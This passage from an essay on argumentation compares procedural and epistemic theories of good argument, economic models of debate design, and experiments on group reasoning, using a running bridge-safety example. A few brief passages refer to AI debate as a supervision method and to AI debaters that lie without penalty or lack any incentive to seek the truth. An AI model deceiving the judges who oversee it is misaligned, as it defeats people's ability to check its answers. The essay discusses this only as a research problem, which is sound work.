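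Garssen and van Laar's most important reply is that a critical discussion establishes only whether the proponent can defend a standpoint against one opponent, given one set of starting points. It does not aim at standpoints that are acceptable "as such". Other people may still use the result. Suppose a councillor follows two discussions, one with a proponent who defends closing the bridge and the other with a proponent who defends keeping it open. She accepts all the starting points, thinks they include everything relevant, and thinks the parties made all the right moves. If only the case for closure succeeds, she will probably come to favor closure. Garssen and van Laar regard this as a further argument addressed to a further critic, not as justification in Siegel and Biro's sense. They think arguing in general is nothing more than coping with criticism.

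Siegel and Biro ask what "coping" means, and find three possibilities:

- Both parties have followed the rules. Then both may have coped, even though neither has changed her mind and the dispute goes on.
- They have followed the rules and one of them has given way. Then coping has nothing to do with whether that person *ought* to have given way.
- One of them has given way because the other's criticism was better. Then the quality of the reasons decides the matter, which is what Siegel and Biro have been saying all along.

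This is their dilemma. Either pragma-dialecticians judge criticism by how well it supports a conclusion, and have in effect adopted the epistemic theory, or they don't, and have stopped talking about what makes an argument good. (Popper, they add, supposedly coped with criticism by switching off his hearing aid.)

They also argue that nobody can separate criticism from support. Suppose someone claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. If Amsterdam had the lowest population density of any European city, pointing this out would be an excellent criticism. Pointing out that it has many beautiful canals would be a hopeless one. The first criticism is better because it gives us a reason to believe that the claim is false.

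A pragma-dialectician could reply that the rules already exclude the argument about canals, since an argument has to be relevant to the standpoint. But someone has to decide whether canals are relevant to crowding. If the parties settle that by agreement too, two people who both think canals are relevant have broken no rule. So the dilemma seems to me hard to escape, though it arises only for those who want the rules to identify good arguments.

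The two sides also disagree about when a person may stop giving reasons. Answering an earlier example, Garssen and van Laar said that the chain of reasons stops only because no opponent challenges the last one. Siegel and Biro reply that a premise needs support when there is a good reason to doubt it, whether or not anyone does. They give a similar example, the belief that the Netherlands lost the 2010 World Cup final to Spain. Someone who watched the match, read the reports and overheard people discussing it has every reason to believe this, unless evidence of a hoax turns up. On their view, the inspector's guess needs support even though the firm accepts it.

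### Could agreement be reliable in the long run?

Botting tries to defend a stronger claim than Garssen and van Laar do. He holds that standpoints that everyone in a critical discussion accepts will generally be epistemically sound. He compares agreement to eyesight, which we rightly treat as a source of knowledge even though it is sometimes mistaken and we can't always tell when.

He explains how the gamblers might correct themselves:

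1. They agree that tails is due, and predict it.
2. They also accept the evidence of their own eyes.
3. Their predictions keep failing, so what they see conflicts with what their method told them to expect.
4. They have to give up something, and they give up the method.
5. They carry this lesson into later discussions, because people don't start each argument with a clean slate.

The gamblers' own commitments have become inconsistent, so nobody has to correct them from outside. Botting draws here on the philosopher Brian Huss, who asked what advice Siegel and Biro could usefully give them. Telling them to choose strong inferences is no use, because they think they already do. A critic can only show them that the gambler's fallacy conflicts with something else they accept, which is what an opponent in a critical discussion is supposed to do. Huss gives up on truth as a goal, but Botting thinks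 that pursuing agreement in this way is a way of pursuing truth.

Botting turns to a dispute from the 1940s. Felix Kaufmann held that a scientific decision is correct or incorrect only relative to the rules and results that scientists accept at the time. Ernest Nagel objected that magic would then be as correct by its own rules as science is by its rules. Kaufmann answered that both accept the test of experience, and that science makes more successful predictions. Nagel, unsatisfied, imagined a patient with two physicians who agree on the facts but reason by different rules. Knowing that each physician's conclusion follows from that physician's own rules does little to reassure the patient, since at least one set of rules must be unsuitable. Botting sides with Kaufmann and treats the preference for rules that solve more problems as another rule within the system.

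Lumer replies that Botting can't explain the progress he relies on. Judging today's rules better than yesterday's requires a measure that applies to both, such as successful prediction. There is no such measure if "correct" only means "correct by the current rules". Botting also can't assume that everyone accepts the test of experience. Believers in a revealed religion, for example, have often kept their commitments consistent by reinterpreting a failed prediction as a divine trial or punishment.

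Lumer also doubts that ordinary discussions improve the way science does. Scientists are trained, write their results down, store them where others can find them, and argue about their methods as well as their conclusions. Most discussions are short and involve a few people, who may take up the subject again with somebody else. He grants that people who agree are often right, but attributes this to the good arguments they used, which the rules permit but don't require.

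I think Lumer's point about the measure refutes Kaufmann, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison with eyesight. Calling eyesight reliable means that what we see is usually there, so Botting has an independent standard in mind whether or not he admits it. His claim is then a factual one about how often agreement is correct, which depends a good deal on feedback. Even the gamblers may learn slowly, because someone who always bets on tails after a run of heads still wins about half the time. The council may never learn, because if it closes a sound bridge to lorries, no lorry will cross it and show that the closure was unnecessary.

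### What surviving a test is worth

In 2023 Siegel returned to the subject in a long paper, *Arguing with Arguments*. Its central claim is that people who argue always put forward sets of premises and conclusions, whose quality doesn't depend on how the exchange went. Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, replies that Siegel has misunderstood what the rules are for. A standpoint that wins by the rules has survived a test, but no one in the Amsterdam school claims that this justifies it.

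Garssen treats invalid inferences and false premises separately. If the engineer makes an invalid inference and the firm fails to notice, the parties have reached only a "quasi-resolution", and the dispute is not really over. Usually someone outside the discussion discovers this, or the parties do in hindsight. As for false premises, Garssen says that no theory of argument has a list of infallible truths to check them against, so people often have to ask experts.

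Garssen also defends the theory's roots in critical rationalism. Siegel had objected that one can't follow Popper and still let people argue *for* a claim. Garssen sees no conflict, because the opponent tests the proponent's reasons and a contradiction still forces somebody to withdraw something.

In *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, Siegel (2024) gives an example in which Willem puts forward both a claim and its negation, then withdraws the negation after Agnes criticizes it. According to Popper, there are no good positive reasons for believing anything, so Willem still has no good reason to believe the original claim. He also had no good reason to withdraw its negation, because a criticism that gave him one would be a positive reason to think the negation false. On this view, an opponent who has seen a standpoint survive every test can accept that it is tenable and still ask why that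 matters.

This is a good argument against Popper's strict doctrine. Popper conceded that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his view, and Siegel and Biro think it needed much more than that. A pragma-dialectician could drop the doctrine and still justify having critics, since everyone in this dispute agrees that people are fallible. But if surviving criticism then counts as some evidence for a standpoint, Garssen can no longer say that testing has nothing to do with justification.

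By this stage the two sides have conceded a good deal to each other:

| | Conceded | Still maintained |
|---|---|---|
| Garssen and van Laar | A discussion can start from absurd premises, and doesn't aim at what is acceptable "as such" | The rules are a genuine standard of reasonableness |
| Botting | A single agreement may be unjustified, and other rules might lead to the truth more often | Agreement under these rules is reliable in the long run |
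| Garssen | Surviving a test is not justification, and parties can miss a bad inference | Judging premises is not the job of a theory of argument |
| Siegel and Biro | Certainty is impossible, and the rules are a good model of how people can reach agreement | The rules don't distinguish good arguments from bad ones |
| Lumer | People who agree are often right, and the procedural rules are a strong point of the theory | Good methods make them right, and agreement doesn't |

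Siegel and Biro have suggested that the two theories may be complementary, because one concerns how to conduct a discussion and the other how to evaluate an argument. Garssen and van Laar say they don't regard the two as competitors either. The remaining question is what people may conclude from a discussion that went well.

### Which kind of procedure is a debate?

The philosopher John Rawls drew a useful distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *pure* procedural justice, no standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure. If people place fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of money they end up with is fair. In *imperfect* procedural justice, there is an independent standard, and the procedure only tends to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant is guilty, but a court can follow every rule and still convict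 an innocent person. (Rawls also describes a perfect kind, in which the procedure is certain to meet the standard. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will be equal.)

Garssen and van Laar have a pure procedure for a narrow question. Their rules settle whether the engineer has successfully defended her standpoint against this firm, from these premises, much as fair bets settle who owes whom. They don't claim that the rules settle whether the bridge can carry lorries. Botting claims that agreement tends to be right about such questions, so his is an imperfect procedure. Siegel, Biro and Lumer also believe in an independent standard, but doubt that these rules are a good way to meet it.

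Garssen's quasi-resolutions are harder to classify. He could compare a missed fallacy to a misdeal at cards, where the result doesn't stand because the players didn't follow their own procedure. This comparison works for parties who agreed to reason logically and then made a mistake, but not for gamblers who agreed at the start to reason as gamblers do, because they did follow their procedure. Garssen can call the gamblers' agreement a quasi-resolution only by using a standard of good inference that they never accepted. So he seems to need an imperfect procedure for inferences, while leaving premises to the experts.

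A defender of debate rules has to claim more or less for them depending on how people will use the result. If the engineer and the firm are choosing between two equally good weekends for repairs, a pure procedure is enough, because neither choice would be wrong. But a driver with a full load needs the deck to hold, and whether it holds doesn't depend on whether the firm persuaded the engineer that it would. For decisions that depend on facts like this, the defender has to claim that debate is a good imperfect procedure.

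That claim is easier to defend than it may look, because the numbered argument shows only that debates can fail, and trials are worth having even though they sometimes fail. But anyone defending the claim has to show that debates held under these rules usually reach the right conclusion, and do so more often than the alternatives. Botting describes a mechanism that might make this true, but gives no figures and leaves open whether other rules would do better. Lumer gives no figures for justified consensus either.

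### The same objection to thinking alone

The epistemic objection applies equally to an engineer who works alone, because she may use any premise and any method of inference she accepts, and she too can accept bad ones. Siegel gives an example of such a mistake, although he uses it against a different theory, which holds that the arguer's virtues make an argument good. John, who is open-minded, humble and careful, watches a roulette wheel come up red ten times in a row. He thinks the matter over by himself and bets on black because another red seems so unlikely. His argument is as bad as the two gamblers' was.

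The problem Huss raises about advice is also worse for someone reasoning alone. John can't tell strong inferences from ones that merely seem strong to him. The epistemic theory explains what is wrong with his bet but not how he could notice it. He would do better with a companion who knew some probability, and Lumer gives this as one reason for arguing with other people, since exposing a belief to a critic makes it safer from error.

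In the case of the mixed-up files, an engineer working alone would probably accept the report, record the cracks as a strong reason to restrict traffic, and recommend a closure. A haulage firm with money at stake might have refused to accept the report in the opening stage, or asked to see the cracks. But once the firm has accepted the report, it can't withdraw that acceptance, whereas the engineer working alone can reject the report whenever she notices that the photographs show the wrong river. An opponent protects her from a false premise only by doubting it before the discussion begins, and a firm that trusts the same inspector is unlikely to do that.

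## Can debate rules be designed so that the better case wins?

Some economists treat debate as a design problem. They assume that each side chooses its arguments to win, and they look for the rules under which a listener who knows less than either side makes the fewest wrong decisions. In Rawls's terms, they are trying to build a good imperfect procedure. They can calculate how good it is, but only under some strong assumptions.

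### Five reports and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a debate small enough to solve completely. Suppose five surveyors have each examined the bridge and written a report recommending either closing it to lorries or keeping it open. The reports are equally reliable, and the council wants to follow the majority but hasn't read any of them. The engineer and the haulage firm have read all five. The engineer wants the bridge closed and the firm wants it open, whatever the surveyors recommend. Each may show the council a report that supports its own side. Neither can alter a report, and the council has time to read only two in total.

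Each of the five reports can favor either side, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. Glazer and Rubinstein count the cases that the council decides wrongly, and they count a case decided by a coin toss as half a mistake.

Suppose first that only the engineer speaks. If the council closes the bridge whenever she can show two reports for closure, it decides wrongly in the 10 cases where exactly two reports favor closure. It makes fewer mistakes if it numbers the reports and requires her two to come from the same group, either reports 1, 2 and 3 or reports 4 and 5. If at least three reports favor closure, two of them must be in the same group, so she never loses a case she should win. If exactly two favor closure, she wins wrongly only in the 4 of those 10 cases where both are in the same group.

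| Format | A best rule | Wrong decisions in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer shows two reports | She wins with two from reports 1–3, or with 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both sides show one report at the same time | The firm wins if its report is next to hers in number, counting 5 and 1 as neighbors | 5 |
| The engineer shows one report, then the firm shows one | The firm wins only with certain replies | 3 |

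These are the replies that count in the last format:

| The engineer shows | The firm wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Report 1 | Report 2 |
| Report 2 | Report 3 or 5 |
| Report 3 | Report 4 |
| Report 4 | Report 2 or 5 |
| Report 5 | Report 1 or 4 |

The engineer wrongly wins under this rule when only reports 1 and 2, or only reports 3 and 4, favor closure. She wrongly loses when only reports 1, 3 and 5 favor closure, because the firm can answer any of them with report 2 or 4.

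Three mistakes is a very good result for two reports. A council that ignored both parties, read two reports at random and tossed a coin if they disagreed would be wrong in 10 cases on average, or 6 if it read four reports. The debate does better because the debaters have read everything, and the council can learn from what they choose to show.

### Why some replies don't count

If the firm could win with any one report in its favor, the engineer would win only when all five supported her, and the council would be wrong in 15 cases. If no reply counted, she would win with any one report in her favor, and the council would again be wrong in 15 cases.

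The restricted list works because a reply also reveals something about the reports that nobody shows. Suppose the engineer shows report 1 and the firm answers with report 3. The firm would have shown report 2 if it could, so the council can infer that report 2 favors closure. Reports 4 and 5 could each favor or oppose closure, and closure has a majority in three of the four combinations. If the firm instead answers with report 4, and would have shown the lowest-numbered report against closure, then reports 1, 2 and 3 must all favor closure.

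No rule of this kind can make fewer than three mistakes. For each report the engineer might show, she is sure to win if that report and all the replies that would beat it favor closure. That gives at most five winning sets:

1. A winning set of two reports causes one wrong win, when only those two favor closure. It also secures three of the ten cases in which exactly three reports favor closure and she ought to win.
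2. A winning set of three reports causes no wrong wins but secures only one of those ten cases.
3. Two sets of two and three sets of three secure at most nine of the ten, which makes two wrong wins and one wrong loss.
4. With three or more sets of two, there are already three wrong wins. With one or none, at least three of the ten cases remain unsecured, and the total is at least four.

(A winning set of a single report would cause five wrong wins by itself.)

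Neither report 1 nor report 3 counts as an answer to the other, so whichever the engineer shows first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one such pair. Someone weighing only these two reports would call it a draw, since they are equally reliable and point in opposite directions. In Dung's framework the attacks are part of the input, whereas here the designer decides what counts as a successful attack, based on what the firm's choice reveals.

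People may already have some sense of this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing about which of two television channels is better, using an expert's report for each weekday. The opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and the student could cite only one in reply. Wednesday's and Thursday's reports both favored the student's side, and 69% chose Wednesday's. Perhaps skipping a day looks like an admission that its report favors the other side. But the students only picked the reply they thought best, and the study didn't test whether that reply would persuade a listener.

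A bigger problem is that listeners don't use numbered lists of permitted replies. Glazer and Rubinstein expect real rules to be easy to put into words. In their example, speakers debate education in five capital cities, two of them in the Far East. A speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This is the best sequential rule that can be stated in those terms, and it leads to 7 mistakes. The listener makes only 4 by hearing one speaker and demanding two cities from the same group. With simple rules, then, the council may do better by hearing only one speaker.

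Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a format that makes no mistakes. The engineer names three reports that she claims favor closure, and the firm wins only if it can show that one of them does not. She can truthfully name three exactly when closure has a majority. The council reads at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they want to study how arguments answer one another, but it may be the most useful idea in the paper for anyone designing a debate. The engineer can claim more than the council has time to check, because the firm will point to the claim to check. Some protocols for AI debate rely on a similar division of labor.

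### Measuring who has more evidence

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, apply the same approach to a larger problem. A politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 historical examples and the other only 8, but the politician doesn't know who has more and has time to check only four from each. Anyone who submits a false example loses at once. Both economists can easily find four true examples, so the politician can't tell from these which of them has more.

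The solution is an arbitrary test that the economist with more examples can pass more easily. For each side, the politician marks at random about 0.45% of all possible sets of four examples. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and if both sides submit marked sets, a coin toss made in advance for that pair of sets decides the winner. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 will be marked. The other can form 70 and will probably have none marked. If the two economists know the rule and each other's examples, this method picks the right side more than 99.99% of the time.

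If neither side knows the other's examples, the politician can rank all the sets at random and choose the side that submits the higher-ranked one. The weaker side then wins only if the highest-ranked of all 36,030 sets is one of its 70, a chance of about 0.2%.

These figures depend on a lopsided split. With 21 examples against 19, the ranking rule would pick the wrong side about 39% of the time. Both rules also count examples without considering their strength, so 32 weak ones beat 8 strong ones. The politician learns which side has more evidence but not much about wages. In other settings, even finding out whether a perfect rule exists can be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

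### What a party's silence reveals

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a single interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the listener is sophisticated and knows what that party wants. Their paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between such parties reveals this information.

Suppose that the firm has the result of a new load test, which found the bridge safe for lorries of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 tonnes, each equally likely. The firm wants the highest weight limit it can get. It may keep the result to itself but can't change it. If it says nothing, a skeptical council can reason as follows:

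1. If silence meant nothing, the council would set the limit at the average, 25 tonnes.
2. A firm with a result of 30 or 40 would do better than that by showing it, so silence means 10 or 20.
3. The council should therefore assume the average of those, 15 tonnes.
4. But then a firm with a result of 20 would show it too, so silence means 10.

The firm gains nothing by hiding the result, an outcome economists call *unraveling*. The reasoning works only if the council knows that the firm has a result and that the firm wants a high limit. A trusting council that sets the limit at 25 tonnes whenever it hears nothing will let 25-tonne lorries cross a bridge that can carry only 10.

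Suppose the engineer has the same result and wants the limit as low as possible. She will show a result of 10 or 20, and the firm will show one of 30 or 40. Even the trusting council now gets every case right, because one side always gains by disclosing. Sufficiently opposed interests can therefore replace the listener's skepticism and prior knowledge. Competition alone doesn't have this effect, since a second haulage firm would hide the same results as the first. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings a listener needs both competition and skepticism.

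### Opposed advocates or one investigator?

Legal systems differ in whether the parties or the judge leads the investigation. In an *adversarial* system, as in the United States and the United Kingdom, the parties investigate the facts and present their cases, while the judge stays neutral and fairly passive. In an *inquisitorial* system, as in France and Germany, the judge directs the collection of evidence, according to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025). The inquisitorial system resembles the inquiry conception in that one person looks for evidence on both sides.

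Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears from the opposing parties with one who investigates alone. In the model, the parties may or may not have learned the facts, and they can withhold evidence but not misrepresent it. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the arbitrator's own investigation is on average as informative as what the two parties know, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof well.

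In a simplified case, the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The engineer has an 80% chance of finding proof of the truth, and the firm has a 40% chance. An investigator has a 60% chance, the average of the two.

- **The investigator** finds the truth 60% of the time and otherwise has to guess, which is right half the time. The council decides correctly in 60% + 20% = 80% of cases.
- **The advocates** show only proof that helps them. If neither shows any, the council should conclude that the bridge is safe, because the engineer would probably have found proof if it weren't. The council is then right whenever the bridge is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, which averages 90%.

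The council has put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence, whether or not that party spoke first or wants to change anything. If it put the burden on the firm instead, it would be right only 70% of the time, less often than the investigator. So the council has to know which party is better informed. In this simple version, the two procedures do equally well if the parties are equally well informed, and the investigator does better if it has more than an 80% chance of finding the truth.

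The 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* adds that better information is more useful to a party that already has a lot of it. In the bridge example, raising the engineer's chance from 20% to 40% doesn't improve the council's decisions, because the firm is still at least as well informed. Raising it from 40% to 60% improves them by ten percentage points. For an investigator, the returns don't increase in this way.

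Shin's comparison takes how much everyone knows as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will look for evidence if the decision maker can reward people only for the decision, not for what they find. Suppose the bridge has a weight limit. The council will close the bridge to lorries if it gets only evidence of weakness, lift the limit if it gets only evidence of strength, and keep the limit if it gets both or neither. Searching for either kind of evidence costs £1,200 and succeeds 40% of the time.

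An advocate who searches gets the decision they want if they find evidence and the other side doesn't, a chance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. A bonus of £5,000 is just enough to make the search worthwhile. A single investigator has to search for both kinds of evidence. The council pays the investigator's bonus only when the evidence changes the decision, because an investigator paid for keeping the limit could earn the bonus by doing nothing. Searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both earns it 48% of the time, because exactly one search must succeed. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be £15,000 to make it worthwhile. On average the council pays the two advocates £2,400 in total and the investigator £7,200. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the investigator to make the second one, because a second discovery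 would be at least as likely to cancel the first as to earn the bonus.

This problem disappears if the council can see and pay for each search, or if the investigator wants to get the answer right. Many human investigators probably do, at least to some extent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that nobody can assume an AI system does. A neutral AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem AI debate is supposed to solve.

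Relying on advocates also has disadvantages. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) find that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker works harder to gather information but reveals less of it. Kim finds that courts can reach less accurate decisions when litigants control expert testimony than when it is centralized.

Advocates also tend to present extreme evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model the adversarial court as relying on each party's most favorable piece of evidence, and the inquisitorial court as averaging a sample. Neither court is better in every case. Suppose that four tests put the bridge's safe load at 30, 31, 32 and 33 tonnes. The average and the midpoint between the extremes are both 31.5. If a fifth test gives 20, the average falls to 29.2 but the midpoint falls to 26.5. However,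 the parties may have better information than an investigator, which Kobayashi and Froeb count in the adversarial court's favor.

### Forged, misunderstood and suppressed evidence

The results in favor of opposed advocates generally assume that the parties can withhold evidence but not forge it, that the listener understands each piece of evidence, and that the parties have opposed interests.

Shin warned that the case for the adversarial procedure might depend on the first of these. Vaccari (2021) tested this in *Competition in Signaling* with a model in which both parties know the truth and can misreport it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. When the facts are extreme enough, both tell the truth. Otherwise they sometimes lie, and the decision maker sometimes chooses wrongly. If the parties differ only in what they want, the decision maker should follow whoever makes the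 more extreme report.

Forgery therefore limits what a debate can achieve even when both debaters know everything. An investigator with good enough information will do better, so Vaccari confirms Shin's suspicion. But that information may have to be nearly perfect, and the result doesn't show that ordinary investigators do better than advocates who sometimes lie.

If debaters can lie without penalty and nobody can check what they say, debate may not help at all. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves this for AI debaters with directly opposed goals. A sensible judge does no worse with the transcript than without it, because the judge can always ignore it. But the judge also does no better, because each debater makes its own answer look as well supported as it can. The council in the earlier examples benefits because some evidence is available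 to only one side, and that difference disappears when debaters can lie without penalty.

The second assumption matters because a rule about who must produce evidence helps little if the council can't tell a dangerous crack from a harmless one. Suppose the council in the simplified version of Shin's comparison recognizes only 70% of the sound proofs it sees and treats the rest as silence. The engineer then succeeds in only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the cases where the bridge is unsafe, and the council's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, slightly below that of an investigator who understands the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein's council likewise has to know what each report recommends, and Heckett and Conitzer's politician has to be able to check every example.

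Two parties whose interests are generally opposed can still want to hide the same fact. If the engineer designed the bridge, she may want to hide a load test result of 10 tonnes as much as the firm does. If neither tells the trusting council about the test, it sets the limit at 25 tonnes. A skeptical council could work out the result from their silence, but only if it knew that the test had taken place and that both wanted to hide a bad result.

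## Do people judge better after debating or after arguing both sides alone?

Economists' models of debate assume a listener who understands the evidence, and the finding that debate can match solitary calculation assumes perfect play. Psychologists and management researchers have tested what people actually do, and their results depend heavily on the task. An *intellective* task, such as a problem in mathematics or logic, has an answer that someone can prove to anyone who has the relevant concepts, while a *judgmental* task does not. Finding out whether the load test predates today's lorries is close to an intellective task, because anyone can look up the dates. Deciding how much a detour past a school should count is a judgmental task.

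### Puzzles with a provable answer

The standard puzzle is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, whereas a vowel on the back of the 7 would.

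In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to 143 undergraduates. About 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) and from 20% to 63% in an experiment that Hugo Mercier and others published in 2016. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

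Some of the gain comes from pooling what members already know. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle, about 43% of groups of six will include at least one of them, and the others only have to recognize a good argument. The rest of the gain presumably comes from groups that worked out an answer none of their members had at the start.

A good argument can change people's minds even when they can't tell how confident the person making it is. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether group members who know the answer win because they sound sure of themselves. In one experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three trick questions. One was to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The answer seems to be 10 cents but is 5.) The students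 then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no hint of how sure that person was. Students gave up a wrong answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, but never gave up a right answer in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

A larger online experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and she looks at Patrick, who is single. Does a married person look at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of the 166 people who made the usual mistake, 65 changed their minds after reading this argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer. None of the 19 who had already understood the puzzle gave up the right answer.

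People who felt very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to change their minds as people who felt less sure. They also seem to have followed the logic, not just the wording. When the researchers changed the question so that "can't tell" became correct, the same argument misled only 1 person in 26.

Trouche and colleagues then had 98 Swiss students solve the puzzle alone and again in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which somebody already had the answer adopted it, even though in four of them that person wasn't the most confident member. The researchers excluded a twelfth such group, which rejected the answer, arguing that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried. Three other groups found the answer although none of their members had started with it.

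Afterwards the students tried two new versions of the puzzle alone. Of the 55 whose groups had got the right answer, 31 solved both, which is good evidence that many of them had learned something from the discussion. The other 24 had agreed to the right answer but could not apply the reasoning to both new versions, so even when a group is right, many of its members can simply be going along with the others.

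Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a correct but counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### When the right answer is hard to show

Confidence matters more once the argument for the right answer becomes harder to make. Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds, first alone and then in groups of four or five:

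| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups that adopted a member's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| B | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| C | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

Problem C, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, was the easiest to solve alone, but the children who solved it had the most trouble convincing their classmates. When the children with the right answer weren't the most confident in their group, the group still got it right in 11 of 12 cases on problems A and B, but in only 4 of 7 on problem C. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child may understand the problem and still find it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

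Adults have the same difficulty. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right gave that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

Discussion can even make people's judgment worse. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, schoolchildren did worse after discussing a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation. Trouche and colleagues reply that 13-year-olds had probably never met this distinction, so the children with the wrong answer may have had the better arguments. They say something similar about certain probability problems that experts argued about for years, where people find arguments for the accepted answer no more convincing than arguments against it.

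This defense is plausible, but it comes close to making the theory impossible to refute, since one can always say of a group that failed that its members lacked the concepts. It also narrows what the theory promises. Discussion helps when somebody can make the right answer obvious to the others, which a council can't count on when engineers themselves disagree about a crack. (Human judges of AI debates often can't check the answer themselves either.)

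On matters of judgment, the advantage of discussion shrinks further. Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that, for questions of perception and general knowledge, combining members' separate answers and giving more weight to the confident ones can reproduce the group's answer. If so, discussion adds little beyond what a simple calculation can provide.

Participants' incentives may also matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* reports that groups do best when their members share incentives but disagree. Opponents in a formal debate disagree but don't share incentives. However, Maciejovsky and Budescu found that people can learn without shared incentives. When they replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to the pooling of information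 and to feedback from the payoffs. Such feedback can be hard to get outside an experiment. For example, a council that closes a sound bridge receives no payoff showing that the bridge was safe.

### Lenient with oneself, strict with others

Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber explain these results with the *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which holds that human reasoning evolved so that people could use arguments to convince others and decide when to let others convince them. In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), they say that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. Someone who wants to convince others has little use for arguments against their own side, and can start with a weak argument and improve it only if somebody objects.

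The theory predicts that an engineer working alone will mostly find reasons for what she already thinks and accept them with little scrutiny, but a haulage firm will examine those reasons closely. In a 2016 review of the evidence, Mercier infers that more disagreement leads to better outcomes because people then spend more effort evaluating arguments than producing them.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Mercier, Trouche and two colleagues asked participants to solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments. Participants then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice this rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. This is strong evidence that people can see faults in their own reasoning but don't usually look for them.

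The claim that people judge others' arguments objectively is less well supported. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same pair of studies. Each side found the study that favored its own view more convincing. So people are also lenient with strangers' arguments when they like the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their results. They suggest that the argument about Linda is so simple that it convinces people before they can start thinking of replies, but few arguments about bridges or elections are that simple.

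Other critics accept the experiments but doubt the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved to give people knowledge and better decisions, but work best when several people reason together. Or people may learn how to argue from their culture. Experiments on students can't settle this, and a council doesn't need to know the answer to make a sound decision.

Moshman points out in a later chapter that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances and how they work. By Mercier and Sperber's own account, this should happen when everyone agrees at the start, because nobody then has a reason to judge the arguments strictly.

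### Arguing against oneself

The people who worked alone on the puzzles gave an answer and at most a reason for it. Nobody asked them to argue the other side. The experiments therefore compare discussion with ordinary solitary thinking, and the solitary testing that Rescher recommends might do better.

A simple way to argue both sides alone is to consider the opposite. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to how people judge evidence that bears on their opinions. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more, presumably because most people think they are already being fair. It also worked better than the first when participants were testing an impression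 of someone's personality, where the usual mistake is to look only for confirmation. The sample was modest, with 150 participants across the two experiments.

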